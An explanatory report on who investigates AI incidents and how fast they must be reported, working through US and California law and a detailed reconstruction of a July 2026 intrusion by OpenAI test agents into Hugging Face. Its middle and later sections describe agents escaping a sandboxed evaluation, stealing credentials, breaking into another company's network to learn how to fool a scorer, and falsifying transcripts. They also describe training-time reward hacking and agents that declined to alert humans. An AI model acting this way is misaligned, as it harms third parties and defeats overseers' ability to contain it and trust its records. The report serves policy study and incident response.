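# Who investigates incidents involving AI systems, and how fast they must be reported

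## What a reporting duty consists of

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, or another body that needs to know, about an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, unauthorised access or loss of control. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have filed comparable reports for decades. The duty is recent for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program and operate software across many fields. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted only two jurisdictions that had adopted such a duty by July 2025, China and the European Union. California enacted its law that September, and New York and Illinois have since passed theirs. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which gave lawyers a real case to apply the rules to.

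In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a regional power company arrives at nine on a Monday and finds that a maintenance account was used overnight to copy network diagrams and try one route after another toward the computers that run the substations. The attempts came seconds apart, and after each failure a new program appeared, written for the machine that had blocked the last one. The intruder may be a skilled crew with good scripts, a criminal using an AI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools), or an agent that nobody told to attack a power company.

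### Noticing an incident and knowing its cause

So far the engineer has detected an incident. Detection includes a first sorting of real trouble from false alarms, and it depends on people more than one might expect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

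Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish it from detection and split it further. Investigators may know that an incident happened but not that an AI caused it, or that an AI caused it but not which one. After an intrusion, they also have to find out whether a person directed the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the evidence such an inquiry is likely to need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The power company has almost none of this. Its network logs show only what the intruder did to its machines. Whoever ran the agent, or the company that trained it, has the agent's instructions and the record of its steps.

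Reporting means telling someone outside the organization about an incident, and the duty to do so can apply before the cause is known. The National Law Review explains that under the proposed US rule for critical infrastructure, a company would have to report a substantiated incident even if it had not yet confirmed the cause.

The power company can lock the account and cut the substations off from its office network without telling anyone, but it cannot stop a model that runs on another company's computers. The people who could stop the model must first hear that something is wrong, so the speed of reporting matters for deciding what to do in an emergency as well as for the paperwork afterwards.

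### The six parts, worked through

A reporting duty has six parts: who must report, what triggers the duty, when the clock starts, how long it runs, who receives the report, and what the report must contain. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the rule that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed to implement a 2022 statute, has a similar list: which entities report, which incidents, how quickly, with what information, and to whom. Here "how quickly" covers both when the clock starts and how long it runs.

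CIRCIA is the obvious law to apply to the power company, although it does not bind anyone yet. Its final rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Some grid companies already report cyber incidents to CISA and to an industry information-sharing centre under a separate electricity standard. This example assumes the CIRCIA rule is in force on that Monday.

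The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the covered entity that "experiences" the incident to report it, so the duty falls on the power company. The company may have a law firm or an incident-response firm file the report, but it remains responsible for reporting.

The duty to report is triggered by a covered cyber incident, which requires something like a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" in a system, or a serious effect on the safety of operations. Failed break-ins do not count. This intruder got in and copied network diagrams but never reached the substations, so somebody at the company has to judge whether that loss of confidentiality is substantial.

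A company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. CISA accepts that staff need some time to check first. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*, the agency expects this to take "hours, not days", with technical experts, not executives, generally making the judgment. If the analysts rule out a careless contractor at three on Monday afternoon, the report is due by three on Thursday.

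The company reports to CISA, which must share the information with other federal agencies within a day. The report describes the affected systems, the likely dates, the weaknesses the intruder exploited and the techniques it used. It also gives any "identifying or contact information" for each actor the company reasonably believes responsible. The company provides these details only as far as they are available and adds new facts in later supplements. The statutory list does not require it to state whether an AI system acted, or acted without human direction. A company that suspects this may volunteer it or include it in the description of techniques, but it fits poorly in a field meant for identity and contact details.

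### Two families of law

CIRCIA is one of several cyber laws that require the attacked organisation to report, whereas the AI laws put that duty on the developer, the company that trained the model. This split follows an older division that Wei and Heim describe between security work, which protects a system from outsiders, and safety work, which protects outsiders from the system. Different regulators have generally handled the two, sometimes through separate reporting channels. If an AI agent gets into a power company's network, the same event is a security incident that the power company has suffered and a safety incident that the developer has caused.

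California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident had to do with the developer's internal use of the model, but it need not identify the victim.

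The power company has traces of an intruder but nothing that identifies it, so its report can be punctual and complete and still describe an unknown hacker. The developer may have a record of an agent that ran all night and opened a great many connections, but this is one such run among an enormous number, and nothing in the record shows that the agent was connecting to a power company. The developer has not discovered an incident, so its reporting deadline has not started. Both companies can fully comply with the law while no authority learns that an AI system broke into a utility. Sidhu and colleagues find more generally that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm.

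Even a developer that knows exactly what happened does not always have to report it. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer can also qualify, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent copied some diagrams and hurt nobody may well not meet this definition.

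A few arrangements connect the two families. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a state portal that takes reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear channel for reporting incidents to them. These arrangements are useful once somebody outside the developer suspects an AI. The engineer with the strange maintenance account has to reach that suspicion unaided, and then work out whose model it was.

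### When the clock starts

It is tempting to rank reporting laws by the length of their deadlines, with 72 hours as strict and 15 days as lax. The comparison means little until one knows what each period runs from. The delay between the start of an incident and the last permissible moment for reporting it is a sum:

*total delay = time until someone notices + time from noticing to the clock start + statutory deadline*

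Lawmakers set the third term and influence the second through the wording of the law. The first depends on how well people and monitors are watching.

Suppose the intruder had been inside the power company's network for 20 days before that Monday. The company's report is due a little after day 23. Investigators then trace the traffic to a developer, which confirms on day 52 that its model was responsible. If the incident is serious enough to qualify in California, and that confirmation counts as discovery, the developer's report is due on day 67. If the law counted 15 days from the incident, the report would have been due on day 15, before anyone knew there was anything to report. People do confuse the two starting points. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly gives the deadline in SB 53 as 15 days "of the incident", although the enacted text counts from discovery.

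The word "discovery" does not by itself settle when the reporting period starts. US defence contractors have the same 72 hours as CIRCIA would allow, but theirs run from discovery, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *Cyber Reporting Considerations*. A commentary on JD Supra adds that the Defense Department's rule has a lower threshold and covers activity that "may have" occurred. A contractor in the engineer's place could therefore have to count from nine in the morning, six hours earlier than the power company. In California, the same word can delay the start. The period there begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and most versions of that include both a serious harm and a model's part in it. A cautious lawyer could therefore argue that discovery has not happened until attribution is well advanced. SB 53 does not define "discover", so its definitions do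 not rule this argument out. Other laws can explicitly tie the deadline to attribution by counting from awareness of a causal link between the AI system and the harm.

Checking afterwards whether a report came in time is harder than it should be, because the dates in reports are ambiguous. The European Commission's draft templates have fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these has a formal definition. "End" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

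### What the reports are for

CIRCIA does not explicitly state its purpose, and companies complained while CISA was drafting the rule that they could not comment sensibly on its scope without such a statement. CISA had to infer the law's aims from the statute and its history. The aims it identified include spotting trends and weaknesses, warning other companies early, helping victims respond and disrupting attackers. CISA concluded from these aims that it needed many reports from every sector, because with only a few it could not tell a campaign from an isolated break-in.

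Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by two main goals, learning and accountability, and find that few systems achieve both. People are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The standard example of a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly issues feedback on the hazards they reveal. The design is hard to transfer to other industries. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted 23 of some 800 companies. Accountability systems require named reporters to report to a regulator, usually when serious harm has occurred. Such systems can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a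 study which found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average.

Wei and Heim leave out another possible goal, emergency response, because it involves "sharply different design considerations". The six parts suggest what those would be. Suspicion would have to trigger the report, since proof comes late, and the deadline would have to be within hours of detection. The report could be three lines long. The recipient would need staff on duty at night, and either the power to act or a direct line to someone who has it. Everyone involved would have to accept frequent false alarms. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works partly this way. It is a single point of contact for pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the agency concerned.

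California's law mixes these purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cites in SB 53, recommended incident reporting as a way to keep learning, to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and to coordinate fixes. In its findings, the legislature also calls timely reports essential for informing authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Fifteen days from discovery is a long time to wait for a report of an ongoing risk. Only the 24-hour deadline is short enough to serve as a warning, and it requires an imminent danger to life.

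The usual compromise is to report in stages, with a brief notice soon after discovery and the findings later. Wei and Heim think this may suit the most severe AI incidents, because it lets officials judge whether to respond while the company is still investigating. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much information about causes the first notice should contain. This matters a great deal in the power company's case. A notice with the cause left blank would reach CISA by Thursday and could prompt a useful warning to other utilities, but nobody reading it would have a reason to call an AI developer.

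## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, from first access to attribution

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its network and could not tell whose it was. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on a test environment without direct internet access to contain them. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's network to look for help in passing the test.

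OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contains the fullest set of times, all in UTC. Because OpenAI is describing its own failure, Hugging Face's separate reconstruction is a useful check where the two accounts overlap.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note on an internal server asking if any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Some agents were already on Hugging Face's site by then, and on 26 May they created a repository there using login tokens that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was part of the July intrusion.

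On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. At 19:50 the next day, according to OpenAI's table of events, responders investigating the outage opened a security incident. They found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026) and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message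 board that afternoon.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The strongest example is the alert of 27 June. The responders that day knew which evaluation was involved and about the message board, two weeks before any data left Hugging Face. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. People at OpenAI had seen most of the evidence, but the staff deciding whether to restart the tests did not have all of it.

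### The intrusion

The agents first took over a program that a customer was running on the machines of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as an outside base. On 10 July at 09:41 they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

Data first leaked from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when a worker (a server that processes uploaded datasets) returned internal settings that included passwords and keys. At 16:07 an agent ran its first commands on a worker. By about 05:00 on Sunday, less than 13 hours later, agents had gone from that one worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed as units). They spent the rest of the weekend collecting credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. Early on Monday they copied private source code. In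 total, they ran code on 41 workers.

The intruders read little customer data, considering how much access they had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Customers' records were untouched apart from technical data about search queries.

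The best evidence on the number of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review of the agents' messages and reasoning by METR, which evaluates AI models, with Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and by Saturday afternoon it accounted for roughly 60% of what they posted. These figures are estimates, because the data missed a small part of the activity and the volume led the reviewers to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

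Hugging Face instead counted the individual steps that the agents took. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 of them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Message traffic in METR's data also peaks on the 11th, which is reassuring because the two counts rest on different records.

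METR also found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, but it could not establish why the runs ended. Some of the decline after Saturday may therefore have been unrelated to Hugging Face's defenders.

### Detection, containment and a notice without a culprit

The date Hugging Face detected the intrusion is the least certain in the sequence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which would normally mean Monday the 13th or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The activity stopped on the 13th, so that would put detection on Saturday the 11th, the day the agents got in. A weaker source, Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More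 Online Services*, says the agents were inside for about three days before anyone detected them.

Most of this would be consistent if an automated signal came on Saturday and staff took it up only on Monday. According to the notice, Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which hints at such a delay. But this is an inference, and either date could be right.

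By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected servers and begun replacing credentials. It had also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

In its notice that day, Hugging Face said confidently that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It did not name a culprit, because it did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both possibilities imply that an attacker chose the model, and Hugging Face did not mention that a developer might have lost control of its own test. It had no way to find out whether a person had ordered the intrusion.

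### How OpenAI recognised its own models

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data on the site was affected. Neither company connected the attack to the OpenAI evaluation that had produced it, although Hugging Face had the attack log and OpenAI was still running the evaluation.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On Sunday 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal credentials. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. By 14:43, while responders were investigating, the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server. At 17:34 an agent completed its original benchmark task, and at 17:37 staff began stopping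 the ExploitGym runs.

The first shutdown came five and a half hours after the alert, on a system that OpenAI owned and could switch off at will. Some of the agents active that Sunday were running on a different unreleased model, which had found keys and code that the earlier agents left behind. Halting only the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion would not have stopped them.

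Responders made the link on 20 July, almost by accident. They had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. Hugging Face therefore had a direct clue to the attacker's identity, although it is unclear when its investigators first saw the clue or understood it.

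OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice. It wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when (OpenAI, 2026). The alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network, nearly six days after the last recorded step of the intrusion. A reader could easily have taken the statement to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face as it happened.

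Reuters soon published a less flattering version. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were, according to the text of the story that skybrian posted online. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

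The companies' own dates are consistent with the order of events in the Reuters story. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and OpenAI's report dates the decisive alert to 19 July. Reuters' identification of the agency as the FBI comes from unnamed sources. The phrase "did not notice" needs some qualification, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents misbehaving several times since May but had not realised that the agents were attacking another company.

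### Switching the models off

OpenAI stopped the test and the models in separate steps. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, along with models derived from it.

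In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, ten days after the alert, staff found another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI needed that long to find every running version even though it had the weights, the machines and a company-wide response team.

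### The intervals

The table measures time from when data first left Hugging Face. The end time of the activity comes from a passage of Hugging Face's technical timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The other exact times come from OpenAI.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since first data left |
|---|---|---|
| A Hugging Face worker returns internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
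| Agents run commands on a worker | 11 July, 16:07 | 11½ hours |
| Agents hold administrator access across several clusters | 12 July, by about 05:00 | 1 day |
| Recorded activity ends | 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
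| The companies link their investigations | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 10 days |
| Staff report the model family shut down | 23 July | 12 days |
| OpenAI shuts down a further version | 29 July | 18 days |

OpenAI did not begin investigating until most of the nine days to attribution had passed. Once its responders had an alert, they traced the activity to their own evaluation and then to Hugging Face within about a day and a half. By then, Hugging Face had been investigating for several days without identifying the model. OpenAI's faster work depended on records that only it had, and on a phone call or message about credentials that happened to reach the right company.

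Published accounts disagree on several of these dates, mostly because they start from different events. Hugging Face's replay starts at 02:28 on 9 July because it includes the agents' work on the outside base. OpenAI's table lists the agents first running code there at 08:30 that morning, and the different starting points do not explain this six-hour gap. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dates the break-in at the company itself to 11 to 13 July, according to Security Affairs' summary of the Reuters story. OpenAI gives the same dates, which also fit the "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure that Hugging Face describes.

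A smaller conflict concerns when the first commands ran. OpenAI's table lists them at 16:07, but its blog post quotes an agent announcing success at 17:24:54. The agent may have been reporting a later run, since several agents used the same technique that day.

Sources give three dates for the first contact between the companies. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Security Affairs' summary, the companies did not discuss the breach until about 20 July. That date probably refers to the first conversation in which both knew they were talking about the same incident. Reports of when OpenAI learned of the breach differ for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) puts it a week after the event, while the Wall Street Journal counted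 about ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation.

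## Investigation by the victim, hired firms, the developer and outside reviewers

Private organisations produced most of the published analysis of the July intrusion. Hugging Face examined its own systems, OpenAI reviewed its models' records, and both companies hired security specialists. Researchers from METR and Redwood checked part of what OpenAI's agents had done. None of these organisations could compel another to hand over evidence, so each relied on its own systems and whatever access others gave it.

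### What the victim could reconstruct

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate security signals from noise, and several signals taken together exposed the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's July notice, the agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys within hours, rather than the days this work would usually take.

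The log depended heavily on luck, because the intruding agents had left records at their outside base on Modal. Schneier reproduces Hugging Face's later explanation that its staff retrieved some of those records while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them against the company's own logs. A victim normally has only the traces on its own machines, so Hugging Face would have had much less evidence if the agents had deleted those records.

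The pattern of activity indicated that an AI was involved. The intruder carried out thousands of small actions from many short-lived sandboxes, and its control channel moved automatically between public services. The software looked like a framework for security-research agents. Signs like these suggest that an AI is choosing the next step, but they don't identify the model, because many models can run inside the same framework and their shell commands look much the same.

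Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 also deciphered most of the code that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. Because it ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the attack data, including stolen credentials, did not have to leave the company.

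Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. The advice suits a company that hosts such models, but it is probably right. METR's reviewers met the same obstacle while working at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI solved it by giving them GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with the companies whose models it tried. A regional utility would be worse off still, since it would probably have neither the hardware nor the expertise to run a large model.

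Hugging Face had more trouble working out what the agents wanted. Their behaviour gave some clues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical timeline, noticed that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The company concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. METR's reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that this was only part of the motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how to fool the scorer. From Hugging Face's side, both motives would have looked like an intruder searching through datasets. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest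 hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough, because an AI classified the motives and the reviewers did not check its work closely.

Hugging Face, the victim, also depended on OpenAI to learn how the agents had got out. In its timeline, Hugging Face mentions a software package server without naming it. OpenAI identified the server as JFrog's Artifactory, and that let other Artifactory users know they might have the same flaw. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Forlini, so the two companies' accounts are less independent than they look.

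A victim's reassurances need careful reading because it has customers to keep. Hugging Face reported that nobody had extracted its databases in bulk or written to them from the servers it examined. Dubach, a technology blogger, points out that these findings cover only what the company examined, and that a lack of evidence in the logs it reviewed does not prove that no data was taken. The agents did obtain a single stored object containing 136 keys. A victim's report can also affect other companies' reputations. Soon after publishing its timeline, Hugging Face revised it to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure but had come in through an endpoint that a Modal customer had left unsecured.

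### Hired response firms and their lawyers

An incident-response firm usually spends its first days preserving evidence, because logs get overwritten and a restarted server loses whatever was in its memory. Its staff copy disks and memory, install sensors across the network and trace the intrusion back to the first point of entry. They also try to find every foothold before the client removes any of them, since an intruder who notices the loss of one may create another. The client wants to know what was taken and whom it has to notify.

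These firms mainly add experience of other intrusions. They can compare an intruder's tools and habits with those of known groups, and a match often gives the first clue to who is responsible. The comparison is probably less useful against AI agents that write new code for each obstacle. It also gives little evidence of whether a human gave the orders. A firm working for the victim can examine the victim's network and whatever it finds on public services, but has no access to a developer's records unless the developer is also its client.

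OpenAI's main outside firm was CrowdStrike, a large American security company. OpenAI lists two jobs for its external advisers, including CrowdStrike: validating key findings and helping to identify changes that would reduce future risk. It also describes CrowdStrike as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning the firm was helping OpenAI's lawyers.

In the United States, a company's lawyers often hire the forensic firm, largely to keep its work confidential. American law protects communications made to obtain legal advice and material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. If the firm works for the lawyers, the company can argue that this protection covers the firm's drafts, emails and final report. The protection doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so a company can't hide the date of a break-in by telling it to a lawyer, and it must still report that date if a law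 requires it.

Courts do not always accept the argument. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the customers suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had prepared for the bank's lawyers. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The evidence included the bank's use of the report for business and regulatory purposes, such as sharing it with four regulators. A cautious lawyer could easily conclude that showing regulators less would better protect a client's report from disclosure in a lawsuit.

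*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), an interview study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to make recommendations, and sometimes not to write a report at all. A regulator may then receive an accurate list of facts but never learn which explanations the investigators considered and dropped, or where they disagreed with the client. This could be a serious loss after an AI incident, because the hardest questions are why a model acted as it did and whether staff should have foreseen it, and few reporting forms have a field for either.

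There is no evidence that CrowdStrike's arrangement kept anything important from the public or officials. OpenAI published a long technical report, but did not specify which findings CrowdStrike validated, what evidence CrowdStrike used or whether it disagreed with any of the findings. CrowdStrike's involvement therefore supports OpenAI's account less than a signed CrowdStrike report would. Hugging Face gave even less detail about its specialists and did not name them in its notice.

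### What only the developer can see

The developer has the model itself and its training history, in addition to an agent's instructions and logs. For many models it also has the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI used AI tools to search these records from millions of past runs.

The search explained the incident much better than Hugging Face could have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. The typical participant was a model that kept working on a task it probably could not solve and was allowed to reason for a very long time.

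OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a full reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no control for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was rewarded for that too. OpenAI found that agents probed the surrounding systems in this way more often as one of the training runs behind the main model progressed.

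These records have gaps. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. METR's reviewers had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by checking the date on its computer. Some of the agents' computing environments also reset themselves, which erased recent activity from the transcripts. OpenAI could not see inside Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face had to tell it that two of the stolen credentials matched a break-in.

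A developer investigating itself also has reasons to look harder for some explanations than for others. OpenAI called the incident an outlier produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It reported that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also wrote that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These claims are plausible, and METR's reviewers thought the switched-off cyber safeguards would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI ran the experiments after the event, knowing what it was looking for, and described several of them as preliminary. The monitoring claim is also less reassuring because OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

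OpenAI's report left out some of the plainest evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report doesn't include the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, or the real agent messages that its staff had already shown at a conference. Hugging Face's timeline is shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. METR's report partly makes up for these omissions by confirming that the instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail.

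A developer's records are most useful for determining whether a human was in charge. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models and spent about ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified organisations that had been targeted and worked with the authorities. In November it reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

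Like Hugging Face, a victim of that operation would have seen commands arriving at machine speed, with no sign of who was behind them. Anthropic could tell that people were directing it because the operators were its customers and their instructions passed through its systems. They had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and that deception was itself evidence of human intent. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily check the finding. Security researchers complained that the report contained none of the usual technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. If the attackers had used a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have had any of this evidence.

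In 2026 Anthropic found that its model had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. As in the OpenAI case, Anthropic was both the main witness and the party responsible, so its account was essential but hard to take on trust.

### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders examine its agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They published their findings on 26 August without having seen OpenAI's report, which came out the same day.

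On the reviewers' first visit, OpenAI began by supplying about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. It later added some 200 transcripts and the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day. On the second visit, the reviewers checked how much the transcripts left out. They took a random sample of messages from the board, picked out 15 about the Hugging Face attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, finding three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, which indicated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

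For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the main board. This time the reviewers could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the action that produced them, and they linked another six to a likely author. They concluded that they now had transcripts of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra data changed the findings as well as the error bars. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name, but on the earlier visits the reviewers had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. One agent using that name had handed out hundreds of assignments, and in its active periods it accounted for about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The reviewers also learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If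 the reviewers had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed both findings.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, then that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

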